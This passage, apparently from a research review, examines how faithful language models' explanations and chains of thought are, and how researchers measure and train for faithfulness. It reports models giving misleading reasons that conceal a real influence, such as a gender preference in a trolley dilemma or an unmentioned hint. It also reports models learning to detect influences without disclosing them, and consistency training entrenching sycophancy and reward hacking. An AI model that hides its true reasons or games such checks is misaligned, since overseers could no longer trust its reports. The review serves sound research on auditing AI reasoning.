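An unfaithful explanation can also help predict a model's decisions. If a model relies on zip codes but the stated reason is debt, and applicants in certain zip codes tend to have more debt, then predictions based on debt will often be right. This is more likely with real records because their features are correlated.

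The measure has particular trouble with admissions of uncertainty. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because it had to pick something. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave the predictor no useful information. Checking it would require asking the same question repeatedly to see whether the choices varied.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

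*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and then get the new case wrong. This happened for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, and for 7.7% of GPT-5.2's. The label is somewhat too strong, since it includes cases where all five predictors would have been wrong without the explanation and cases where the target model's answer changed by chance.

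One of these cases involved a self-driving car with failed brakes. If it continued, it would hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. Each group had two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2's answer was to continue. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians when it could hit a barrier instead.

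The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still favoured continuing, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also chose to swerve, even though it had justified its first choice with a principle against actively causing harm.

Both models apparently preferred to spare the women and gave a more respectable reason. Comparing their explanations with each other wouldn't have exposed this, because their reasons were similar. Each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked this example from thousands of pairs, so repeated answers would make the evidence stronger.

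Across the datasets, hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, but changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

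In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and called her executive job the dominant factor. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

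An explanation may help a predictor without containing any information that only the target model could have. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer to the original case. The predictors still had to predict what the target model would do. The researchers excluded predictors from the same family as the target model or the model that wrote the explanation, and used only the top three models in each family.

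| Family of the target model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage of its own (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, and none of the uncertainty intervals included zero. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. In one example of how this could work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed her tenure of less than two years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second case,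 she had a longer tenure and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

But such cases can't be common, because the substitutes preserved between 88% and 95% of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the 4.3-point advantage is only about one more correct prediction per hundred. A capable model given only the case and the answer can therefore provide most of what makes these explanations useful. This fits the BNY study, where different models cited many of the same factors for a client.

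That doesn't make the shared part of the explanations unfaithful. If two banks refuse applicants for having high debts, an accurate explanation of one bank's refusal will also be accurate for the other's. Similarly, a substitute may work well because both models used the same criteria. But it may also work because both models give reasons that merely sound sensible, or because any explanation makes the predictor less likely to expect a change. The swap experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it measures only how much better a model's own explanation works than a substitute.

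The source of this small advantage is also unclear. A reasoning model can consult its own trace when it explains itself, which requires no insight into its internal workings. The Gemma models don't write such traces, and the researchers treat the models' 1.7-point advantage as evidence of introspection. However, the prompts randomly asked for the explanation either before or after the answer. When the explanation came first, it could have shaped the answer, and a model that reasons in a certain way about one case will probably reason similarly about the next. Comparing only cases where the answer came first would test introspection better.

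The results for different levels of reasoning fit the researchers' interpretation better. The researchers swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at four reasoning levels. If the advantage came mainly from reading a trace, it should have been smallest with reasoning switched off. Sonnet's advantage was smallest without reasoning, at 3.4 points compared with 4.9 to 6.5 at the other levels. But GPT-5.2's was largest without reasoning, at 8.9 points, although the uncertainty interval runs from 4.5 to 13.2.

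### Human predictors

Hong and Roth compared judges' predictions about older models, including GPT-4, with and without explanations. Explanations raised the accuracy of their weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the judges being more willing to guess when they had an explanation. They had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, and without explanations the weaker judge scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions that came with extra background facts.

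Explanations made those judges less likely to repeat the target model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. In the NSG experiments, explanations made predictors less likely to expect changes that didn't happen. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends partly on which mistakes the observer would make without it.

People benefited much less. With explanations, the accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which would be an NSG of about 5%. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One person predicted the model's answer correctly before seeing an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. After reading it, the person sensibly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, but this prediction was wrong.

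The language-model judge agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. High scores with automated predictors, like those in the NSG study, therefore don't show that people would find the same explanations useful.

### Predicting summaries and medical advice

An observer can't be expected to predict the exact words of a model's summary, so in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke each explanation into separate points. If the explanation was that a summary of a news story should cover the key event and include quotations, they gave the model another story with both and checked whether each appeared in the new summary. Precision is the share of points that appeared.

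In the human evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The evaluation included no comparison with predictions made without the explanation. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so an explanation that gave this as a rule would score well even if the rule had nothing to do with how the model wrote the first summary. Swapping in another model's explanation would show how much of the precision comes from such generic rules.

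The medical scores have the opposite problem. Limpijankit and colleagues describe a person who gets chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest a longer warm-up, then change its advice when the person mentions a new supplement with a lot of caffeine. Its first explanation could be faithful even though its recommendation changed.

### When one model's reasoning convinces another

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) inserted one model's chain of thought into another model's reasoning and checked whether the second model reached the same answer. The second model was answering the question itself rather than predicting another model's choice.

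The experiment used five open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Another language model first removed any statement of the answer from the reasoning the models would share. On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between the models' answers from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%. Agreement was highest when several models had written the reasoning together, one sentence at a time.

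Shared reasoning led the models to the same answers, wrong as well as right. gpt-oss-20b got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning but 24% with reasoning from the smallest model. The smallest model improved from 14% to 34% with reasoning from QwQ-32B.

Pal and colleagues distinguish this property from faithfulness. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's zip code but writes a persuasive argument about debt, other models that read the argument may refuse the loan too. Their agreement would show that the argument supports a refusal, but not that it caused the first model's refusal. The property may be closer to plausibility. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare tended to rate reasoning higher when it produced more agreement between models, although the study compared only four sources of reasoning.

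## Can the measures tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

A faithfulness score would be easier to trust if different measures gave similar results. To check this, Parcalabescu and Frank built the Comparative Consistency Bank, which applies seven earlier tests to the same 11 models and five tasks as CC-SHAP. (They count eight earlier tests but name seven.) The table shows how often two of the models passed six of the tests when judging how two sentences were related.

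| Test | What the researchers do | The model passes if | LLaMA 2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | Insert a word in the question | Its answer stays the same, or its explanation mentions the word | 65% | 58% |
| Biasing Features | Add a hint that suggests an answer | Its answer stays the same, or its reasoning mentions the hint | 1% | 100% |
| Early Answering | Cut the chain of thought short | Its answer changes | 53% | 0% |
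| Filler Tokens | Replace the chain of thought with dots | Its answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Adding Mistakes | Insert a mistake in the chain of thought | Its answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the chain of thought | Its answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

A researcher could call LLaMA 2-7B's explanations mostly faithful or almost entirely unfaithful, depending on the test. GPT-2's scores were extreme because its answer hardly ever changed, whatever the researchers did to its reasoning, so it failed every test that requires a change and passed the others. Its average over the six tests is 43%, close to LLaMA 2-7B's 47%, which shows that such averages mean little.

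The other models' scores probably also depend on how easily their answers change. Early Answering cuts the chain of thought short and Paraphrasing rewords it, but a changed answer is a pass in Early Answering and a failure in Paraphrasing. On this task, a model's two percentages add up to between 89 and 105 for ten of the 11 models, as we would expect if the two edits were about equally likely to change the answer.

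Chance is a smaller problem. With 100 cases per task, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Scores also vary between runs because the model writes new text each time. A new explanation may or may not contain the inserted word, and a new chain of thought may lead to a different answer. Neither kind of noise could explain the gap between 1% and 65%, but small differences between models are unreliable.

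Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether explanations that passed a test had higher CC-SHAP scores. The Counterfactual Edits test matched CC-SHAP best. Their correlation was at least 0.1 in 23 of 55 combinations of model and task, compared with about nine expected by chance. Only two of the correlations reached 0.3.

The disagreement doesn't show that either measure is wrong, because the tests check different properties. Suppose an applicant's zip code leads a model to write an argument about debt, and that argument leads it to refuse the loan. If replacing the argument with dots reverses the refusal, the model passes Filler Tokens, but it still fails any test that requires the argument to mention the zip code.

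### Building in the right answer

To find out which measures detect unfaithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava created them by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edited one version of the model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

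Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a measure gives the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one:

D = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

The idea comes from work on attributions, where random numbers can serve as the unfaithful explanation. Random words wouldn't work as an explanation in prose, so Zaman and Srivastava edited the models instead. Here is a small invented example:

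| Pair | Score of the faithful explanation | Score of the unfaithful one | Faithful one higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No (tie) |

The diagnosticity is 2/4, or 0.5. Now suppose the measure outputs only pass or fail, with a pass for scores above 0.7. All eight explanations fail, every pair is a tie, and the diagnosticity drops to 0. A coin toss between pass and fail would score 0.25, because half the pairs would tie. Zaman and Srivastava nonetheless compare every measure with a baseline of 0.5.

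Their benchmark has four tasks. The first is checking facts, as in the Paris example. In the second, the model completes analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". Its answer relies on both cities being capitals or, after an edit that changes some capitals, only on both being cities in those countries. In the third, it counts objects. Two of "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" are fruits, and the count is still two after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture. In the fourth, it answers questions that take several steps, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Genghis Khan had seven children according to one version of the model and eleven according to the other.

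In the main experiment, the researchers made the edits by adding the new facts to the prompt and used explanations written in advance to match the edits. Each table cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
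| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| *Chains of thought* | | | | |
| Early Answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
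| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure because it was significantly above 0.5 in five of its eight results, but it never exceeded 0.61. No measure was significantly above 0.5 on the multi-step questions.

The scores near zero reflect ties more than the quality of the measures. Simulatability here means how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer, and both explanations in a pair usually help equally because they support the same answer. Counterfactual Edits adds a random adjective or adverb, which an explanation written in advance is very unlikely to mention, so both explanations presumably pass or fail together. Ties also complicate the paper's finding that numerical scores work better than pass-or-fail verdicts. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens' score rose from 0.01 to 0.82 when the measure used the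 change in the answer's probability instead of only whether the answer changed. Counting each tie as half a success would make that comparison fairer.

The best results for Qwen also depended on the set-up. When Qwen wrote its own explanations of the facts, the score for Filler Tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.48 and the score for Early Answering from 0.75 to 0.50. Both scores fell about as far when the researchers used MEMIT, which edits a model's parameters instead of its prompt. Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing methods gave similar results, with correlations across the measures of 0.91 for facts, 0.90 for analogies and 0.96 for counting. But without two measures that score almost zero under both methods, the correlations are about −0.37, 0.89 and 0.15.

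The measures didn't consistently improve with larger models. In the counting task with Qwen 2.5 72B, Paraphrasing reached 0.94 while Filler Tokens fell to 0.08, so Filler Tokens nearly always scored the unfaithful explanation higher. This is probably because the prompt still contains the edited fact, so the model can answer without an explanation that repeats it. An unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt and may affect the answer, so replacing it with dots makes a bigger difference.

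### Did the edits install the intended reasons?

If an edit fails to give the model the intended reason for its answer, no measure can detect that reason. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by comparing the model's perplexity on the explanations in each pair. Perplexity is lower for text that the model assigns a higher probability, so it should be lower for the explanation that matches the edit. It was lower in nearly all pairs for facts, but in fewer than half for analogies. They suspect that the analogy edits conflicted with facts the models had learned too well, such as famous capitals.

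This casts doubt on the highest scores in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.90 and 0.94 for Gemma's analogies. The explanations in that task also follow two fixed patterns, one about capitals and one about cities. If the faithful explanation always follows the same pattern, a measure will look excellent or terrible depending on whether it happens to give that wording higher or lower scores. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.35 and 0.32 for Qwen are consistent with this. In the fact-checking task, researchers could rule this out by scoring both explanations on both versions of the model, because each explanation is faithful to only one version.

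Low perplexity isn't proof that an edit worked, either. A sentence will have lower perplexity if the prompt has just stated the same fact, whether or not the model used that fact to answer. In the fact-checking task, the edit should also change the answer from yes to no, so a changed answer is some evidence that the model used the edit. In the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit. A model that relied on its original knowledge instead of the edit would still give the expected answer, and the benchmark would mislabel its explanations.

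The low scores therefore don't prove that the measures are useless, but they give researchers little reason to rely on any of them.

### Must a faithful explanation mention a hint?

Many claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on hint tests, listed as Biasing Features in the first table. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that these tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain of thought may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the process accurately.

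They first reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the correct options in solved examples and the suggested option in the question. When the hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it.

Many of those chains passed other tests. The Filler Tokens test classed more than 20% of them as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. Another test, FUR, trains a model to forget one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the model gives a different answer when it responds without a chain of thought. For Llama 3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that FUR could test passed, whatever the task or hint.

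That evidence depends on measures that have problems. In the paper's own benchmark, the pass-or-fail version of Filler Tokens almost never separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. FUR passes a chain if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. If forgetting a step had a 13% chance of changing the answer by accident, about half of all five-step chains would pass. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) studied such accidents and found, according to Sun's summary, that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially.

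Zaman and Srivastava next sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those in which the answer switched to the hinted one. If *c* of these *n* responses mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose. The researchers take the rise as a sign that many of the single explanations were incomplete, and they argue that occasional, random faithfulness wouldn't produce such different curves for different hints.

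But those curves could result from differences in how often models mention each hint. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, faithful@*k* is 0.10 for one response and 0.84 for sixteen. If one response in a thousand mentions it, faithful@*k* for sixteen is below 0.02. The steep and flat curves may therefore show only that models mention professors more often than metadata. Also, a user who reads one explanation doesn't benefit from the other fifteen.

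The third piece of evidence is stronger. The researchers separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though none of the chains mentioned the hint. Direct effects were generally larger for metadata, and indirect effects were generally larger for black squares.

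So these chains did more than justify an answer the model had already chosen, but they could still mislead a reader. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided scientific argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer. The reader would see the argument but not what made it one-sided.

Whether the omission counts as unfaithful depends on the explanation's claim. An explanation that gives debt as one reason for a refusal is consistent with the zip code having mattered too, but one that supposedly lists the three most influential factors and leaves out the decisive one is false. Hint tests work well for checking whether a model's explanation mentions a known influence. Zaman and Srivastava accept them for that purpose without claiming that all chains of thought are faithful.

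Hint tests also need a reliable way to decide whether a chain mentions the hint. The three classifiers that Young compared gave noticeably different rates. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge the chains, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged did mention it. They repeated the Filler Tokens and FUR tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

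### Newer tests with known answers

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests its measures on two models, one of which ranks as more faithful according to labels of what the models verbalised. One measure, how much the answer's probabilities shift when researchers remove the chain of thought, separated the models clearly but ranked them in the opposite order to the labels. Measures based on uncertainty about the answer and on the answer's sensitivity to small changes matched the labels' order, but with only two models, a useless measure has an even chance of doing so. The labels' order may also be wrong if verbalising an influence isn't the same as being faithful.

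Another recent way to validate the measures, listed by Sun, is to have experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that such judgements may be unsound, because people can see little of what happens inside a model.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) design tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed, which avoids both editing and expert opinion. For example, a puzzle might have a wrong answer that a model can reach only by applying the rules in the wrong order. If the model gives that answer but its chain of thought applies the rules in the right order, the chain of thought is unfaithful.

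BonaFide is a collection of 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. It scores measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Unlike diagnosticity, AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so 0.5 is a fair baseline even for pass-or-fail tests.

Most measures did little better than chance. They also tended to give one verdict more often than the other, and they became less accurate as chains got longer. The best score for whole chains was 0.70, so the measure would still rank three in ten pairs wrongly. A different measure had the best score for individual steps, 0.59. Both took a lot of computation to run, and neither kept its advantage in other settings, so a measure that worked on these tasks might not work on loan decisions.

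## What happens when models are trained to score well on these measures?

A developer can train a model to give explanations that score higher on any of these measures. This also tests the measure, because training tends to produce whatever changes raise the score most easily. If the score can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful, a high score is weaker evidence that they are faithful, especially for a model trained on that measure.

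Suppose an applicant's zip code leads a model to refuse a loan. When asked why in ten separate conversations, the model cites high debt eight times and the zip code twice. Of the 45 pairs of explanations, 29 (64%) agree. If the developer trains the model to repeat its usual reason, agreement rises to 100%, but the share of faithful explanations falls from 20% to zero.

### Learning from consistent examples

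An early method came from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. They trained LLaMA-2 13B, a small and now very old model, on artificial examples of consistent explanations:

1. They took a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly".
2. GPT-4 wrote related questions that the explanation should settle, such as "Can penguins fly?"
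3. Claude 2 answered and explained the new questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the first explanation.
4. LLaMA-2 trained on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

In the paper's illustration, the answer to the penguin question is that all birds can fly, so penguins can too. This answer is perfectly consistent but false. None of the steps checks whether the first explanation is true, or whether it describes how LLaMA-2 reached its answer.

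Chen and colleagues scored the result with the precision measure from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using a language model to predict the follow-up answers from the explanations. On the four training datasets, average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4% for related questions and from 73.7% to 77.1% for rephrased ones, a relative gain of about 4.5%. In the paper's results, precision fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on the rephrased questions of one dataset, BoolQ, although the paper reports an improvement on every dataset and for both kinds of question.

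The researchers also checked whether the model could raise its score by writing longer or shorter explanations, and found no correlation between length and precision. Accuracy rose by an average of about two percentage points across the seven new datasets, but fell on three of them. When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data instead of relying on GPT-4 and Claude, precision on one dataset rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

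A comparison with predictions made without the explanations would have been more informative. LLaMA-2 learned from answers that other language models had written, and another language model then predicted its answers. Training may therefore have made its answers easier for a language model to predict even without the explanations.

### Learning to draw on the same words

Admoni and colleagues trained models to increase the agreement between the words that drive an answer and the words that drive its explanation. They had already scored five explanations for each answer, and they paired the one with the highest Spearman coefficient with the one with the lowest. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

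For Llama 3.1-8B on common-sense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, the average coefficient rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Training only on the best explanations lowered the average coefficient to 0.107, apparently because the model needed the contrast with rejected ones to learn what distinguished a high-scoring explanation.

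The gains carried over to two datasets not used in training, where the average coefficient rose by 9.5% to 14.3%. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, which is roughly true of the datasets used for training, but on one of the new datasets the larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.7% after it had trained on the common-sense questions. The method did little for Qwen2.5-7B. Its worst explanations improved from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and its median ones fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

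Training models on one attribution method, layer integrated gradients, hardly changed their scores under another, LIME (the larger model's score on common-sense questions stayed at 0.177). Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. They argue that training did not exploit the quirks of a single method, because cosine similarity also rose even though they had trained only on Spearman's coefficient. However, both scores come from the same attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both.

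In the paper's comparison, LIME and layer integrated gradients chose the same best explanation out of five in about 20% of cases, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would produce the same figures, so the result is more worrying than the paper suggests when it calls this moderate agreement. If either method reliably picked out the most faithful explanation, the other would pick it no more often than chance.

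People would not have noticed any of this from reading the explanations. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and those from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3, compared with 2.88 for those from the trained models.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

In a July 2026 reinforcement learning study, Cheah and colleagues tied the model's explanations to its behaviour. They edited a question by inserting a neutral word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the edit changed the model's answer. They then gave the model the edited question and its answer in a new context and had it write 16 explanations.

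An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an edit that had changed the answer, or left out an edit that hadn't. Otherwise it received 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards within each group of 16 explanations. If four of them mention a hint that changed the answer, those four become more likely and the other twelve less likely. Half the edits in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the edit, or never did, would receive an average reward of only 0.5.

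Before training, Phi-CCT (the correlation between influence and mention) was close to zero. For inserted words, it rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, and up to 0.691 on datasets outside the training data. The paper gives the same three hint figures for a different experiment, so one set may be a copying error.

A model can learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to disclose it. In that other experiment, the models became much better at answering yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their answer. Their written explanations still left out the influential edits, and often claimed that the word had no effect.

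Cheah and colleagues looked for two shortcuts. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations when they correctly mentioned an edit. But their explanations got shorter, particularly when they mentioned no edit, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant by accident. Shorter explanations may also leave out context that a reader needs.

The skill mostly did not transfer between inserted words and hints. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words, but training on hints gave no comparable benefit for inserted words. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

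The balanced data also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a Phi-CCT of 0.536 means the model mentions about 77% of influential edits and 23% of the others. If only 1.4% of edits were influential, as Siegel and colleagues found on one dataset, fewer than 5% of the edits Llama mentioned would have been influential.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

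In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, write before answering. They added a cue to a question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the target model's reasoning and predicted what that model would answer without the cue.

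If the prediction was wrong, the target model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, and had up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicted correctly. Training then minimised this loss:

*L* = −*R* log *p*(good) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(bad))

Here *p*(good) is the probability the model assigns to reasoning and its answer when the reasoning led to a correct prediction, and *p*(bad) is the same probability when the reasoning led to a wrong prediction. The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone. Rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model writing faithful reasoning by chance.

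Hase and Potts scored models by the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced answers. A model that always claimed to be influenced would score √(1 × 0), or zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points, far more than explaining the test to the model in the prompt or giving it more reasoning effort did.

The researchers also trained models on ordinary related questions without cues, such as the same question about a different substance, but the simulator's accuracy there rose by only about two points. The large improvement also did not extend to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence without getting much better at describing their reasons in general.

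### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for self-consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each response on its own, but some faults appear only when responses are compared. A reply that flatters one user's opinion may look sensible until a user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite reply. They propose adding a second term to the usual training objective:

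maximise *L*(θ) + λ E[*c*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)]

*L*(θ) is the usual objective for a model with parameters θ. The function *c* is 0 if the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ to the related inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are consistent and −1 if they aren't. E is the average over the model's responses, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

Training models to score well on these measures often requires no correct answers, which makes it attractive for explanations, since researchers rarely have correct ones. Pres and colleagues also argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing consistent responses, so existing language models can do the judging.

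They accept that a model could satisfy *c* in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. "I considered the whole application" is consistent with almost any other explanation. They propose also training for helpfulness and specificity, which would discourage vague explanations but not specific false ones, such as those from the model that blames every refusal on debt.

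Pres and colleagues concede that self-consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and that a model could follow a coherent but unfaithful policy. One of their two replies is that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report any intention to deceive. But this assumes that the training produced faithful explanations, which is the point in dispute.

Their other reply is that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks become more varied. This is more convincing if the checks involve the model's behaviour, because a model can keep giving the same false reason however often the question is repeated or reworded.

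There is experimental evidence that consistency training can strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven methods that make a model's outputs more consistent. The results depended on the fault:

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training examples) | 72% of 160 |
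| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% of 175 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong arithmetic) | 25% of 174 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it was already stable. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. Training a model on its own most likely responses, without selecting or refining them, did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that those steps caused the increase.

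Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base Llama 3.1 models but left it almost unchanged in the versions trained to follow instructions. The experiment tested behaviour, not explanations, but a false reason that a model gives nearly every time is stable in the same way, so consistency training might well reinforce it.

### Did the explanation change, or the behaviour?

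Training can make a model's explanations match its behaviour better by changing either the explanations or the behaviour. A model that decides by zip code but cites debt could start citing the zip code, or it could start deciding by debt. Pres and colleagues call the first kind of training self-description and the second self-alignment, and they expect each to help the other.

Both leave the model with faithful explanations, and applicants might prefer the second, in which the model changes its decisions to fit its explanations. But that model has not become better at reporting its reasons. Its explanations of earlier refusals are still false, and an auditor who wants to know how the original model decided learns nothing from the new one.

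Chen and colleagues give an example of each. When asked whether a television series would get a fourth season, the original LLaMA-2 explained that shows are typically cancelled after three. That rule was far too general, and the trained model gave a more precise explanation. The other question was which of two Marvel films came out later. Both versions gave the same release dates in their explanations, yet precision rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the trained model changed its answers to related questions. They don't report how often each kind of change occurred.

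Admoni and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also compared the trained model's explanations with the original model's answers. The table shows the average Spearman coefficients on common-sense questions.

| Model and attribution method | Original model answers and explains | Original model answers, trained model explains | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
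| Llama 3.1-8B, layer integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
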